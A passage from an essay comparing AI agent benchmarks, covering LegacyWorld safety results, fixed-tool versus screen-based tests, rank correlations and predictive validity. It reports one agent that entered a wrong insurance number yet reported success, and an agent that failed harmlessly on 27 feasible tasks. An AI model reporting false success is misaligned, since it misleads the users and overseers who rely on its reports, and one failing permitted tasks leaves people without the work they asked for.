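| Agent | Correct completion | Harmless failure | Wrong result or side effect |
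|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 |

In one run, an agent added a new dental patient and reported success. The record in the database looked plausible, but its insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A checker that only looked for a new patient would have passed this run.

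The researchers measured safety as the share of runs that ended in a correct completion or a harmless failure. GPT-5.4 scored 100% by completing one task and failing harmlessly at 27 others, all of which were possible. In Zhou and colleagues' study, it was the best GUI agent and passed 59.1% of the tasks. The two studies used different tasks, but the gap is so large that the scaffold in the safety test may not have suited the model.

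*LegacyWorld* shows that some agents can operate software that has no convenient API, which a fixed-tool test can't show. It is weaker evidence that agents can work out the steps themselves, because experts had written step-by-step instructions for every task. In a second experiment, a language model wrote the instructions from a recording of an expert doing the task. With these instructions, Opus 4.6's completions fell from 22 to 14, while its wrong results stayed at three. The agents therefore depended heavily on good instructions, though worse instructions mostly led to harmless failures.

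The study has only one run per agent, task and type of instruction, so differences of two or three tasks mean little. The agents date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### What fixed-tool tests measure better

Every task in τ-bench has a simulated customer and a set of rules. GAIA's questions and almost all of the original OSWorld's tasks have no customer who changes their mind and no company policy that forbids the most obvious solution. An agent could be excellent at finding facts and operating spreadsheets but still refund a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't cover.

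A fixed list of functions is also realistic for some jobs. An airline building its own support agent would probably give it functions for looking up bookings and issuing refunds, because calling functions is faster than clicking through a website and easier to restrict. For that airline, a τ-bench score is more relevant than an OSWorld score, even though τ-bench gives the agent less freedom. Mialon and colleagues' objection is stronger for a general assistant that has to work on websites whose owners have not built functions for it.

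OSWorld 2.0 brings the two kinds of test only slightly closer together. *OSWORLD 2.0* lists guessing instead of asking the user as a recurring failure, but only six of its tasks require information from a simulated user. That is too few to measure precisely how well an agent asks for what it needs. A benchmark like τ-bench, in which the agent has to talk to a customer in every task, provides far more evidence.

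### Do the two kinds of test rank agents alike?

Zhou and colleagues tested three models both with prepared commands and with the screen. Models that scored nearly the same with the commands scored quite differently with the screen, as Mialon and colleagues' objection would lead us to expect.

| Model | Prepared commands | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.3% | 55.9% |
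| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 49.1% |

The three models were within four tasks of each other out of 440 when they used prepared commands, but GPT-5.4 passed about 44 more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 when they used the screen. Missing commands may have kept all three CLI scores low and hidden real differences in how well the models use tools. A higher score was still possible, since GPT-5.5 reached 48.2% with the same commands. The CLI agents also used different scaffolds, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

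Broader comparisons find that the rankings partly agree. Hardy and colleagues compared the Princeton project's nine benchmarks, including GAIA and Online-Mind2Web, with four outside benchmarks. Two of the four test function calling and customer service with fixed tools. For each pair of models, they checked whether both rankings put the same model ahead. Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench, summarises the result:

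τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Outside benchmark | Models | τ with the average score | τ with the adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 0.87 (0.38 to 0.98) |

The adjusted ranking is meant to remove the effects of particular scaffolds and benchmarks. Seven models make 21 pairs, so 0.71 means that 18 pairs were in the same order and three in the opposite order. The 95% intervals in brackets are so wide that the true agreement could be weak or almost perfect. The nine benchmarks also include τ-bench's airline tasks and several coding tests, so these correlations don't show how well a fixed-tool test predicts GAIA or OSWorld in particular.

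*General Agent Evaluation* describes a more balanced experiment, which ran every combination of five agents and three language models on six benchmarks covering software engineering, customer service, deep research and personal assistance. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 between those benchmarks. A correlation of 0.85 is high enough for one test to replace another for a rough ranking, but at 0.32 a company that chose an agent by the wrong benchmark could easily end up with a mediocre one for its own purpose.

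This supports a moderate version of GAIA's objection. Fixed-tool scores give some indication of general ability, because a model that reasons well tends to do better on most tests. But they don't replace testing an agent on a screen or the open web if it will work there.

### From a score to useful work

Agreement between benchmarks still doesn't show that any of them predicts useful work. OSWorld's tasks are realistic but small. According to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, the median task needs six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only 5% need more than 50. In real work, such tasks are usually parts of a larger job. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0, so its score on short tasks was a poor guide to how well it would do on longer ones.

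*Agents' Last Exam* uses projects from professionals, so it comes closer to paid work, though most of its tasks don't depend on a graphical interface. *Remote Labor Index* gives agents freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. *TheAgentCompany* simulates a software company in which an agent may need to ask a colleague for information. On *Computer Agent Arena*, users give the same request to two agents and vote for the better one.

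Each method has a weakness. A client's acceptance is close to what an employer cares about, but judging whole projects is slow and expensive. Tests in a simulated company can be repeated, but the simulated colleagues are probably more patient and helpful than real ones. Users can vote on tasks that matter to them, but they may prefer an agent that looks competent and miss a wrong number in a spreadsheet. To find out whether OSWorld or GAIA predicts any of these outcomes, researchers would need to run the same systems, with the same scaffolds, on both the benchmark and these other tests.

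Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity, meaning how well their ranks on one set of tasks predict their ranks on another. Their main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 for planning tasks (20 teams) and −0.13 for tasks that agents had to carry out (13 teams).

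The second figure has a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have had some predictive value. The teams may also have been close in ability, in which case small chance differences would reorder them even if the public tasks could separate strong agents from weak ones. On the planning tasks, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so the public ranking contained many ties. The average planning score also fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks, which suggests that the public scores overstated performance.

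The researchers suggest three checks of increasing difficulty. The mildest uses new tasks of the same kind. A harder check uses a different subject, for example ranking agents on cooling systems and then testing them on hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, changes the names of machines or adds irrelevant details. They also propose a combined score,

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in rank) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks),

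where α, β and γ are weights that they have not yet set. An agent therefore does best if it scores well on average, keeps its rank on new tasks and performs evenly. One problem with this formula is that it also penalises an agent whose rank improves on new tasks. More fundamentally, all three checks compare one set of test tasks with another. They can reveal a fragile ranking, but only results from actual work can show that a stable one is useful.

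A single score also can't settle trade-offs that depend on the user. In one maintenance study that Patel and colleagues describe, a simple search method was 50 to 68% accurate and answered in 9 to 20 seconds. A more thorough one reached about 90% but took around two minutes. A technician standing beside a stopped machine might prefer the quick answer, while an engineer planning next month's repairs would probably wait.

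The time needed to fix mistakes can matter even more. Suppose an office uses Claude Opus 4.6 for the 28 *LegacyWorld* tasks, and each correct completion saves an employee five minutes. The 22 completions save 110 minutes. If finding and repairing each of the three wrong results takes an hour, the office loses 180 minutes and ends up 70 minutes worse off. If each takes 20 minutes, the office gains 50 minutes. The benchmark score is 79% in both cases, so the office needs to know how long mistakes in its own work take to fix before it can tell whether the agent is worth using.
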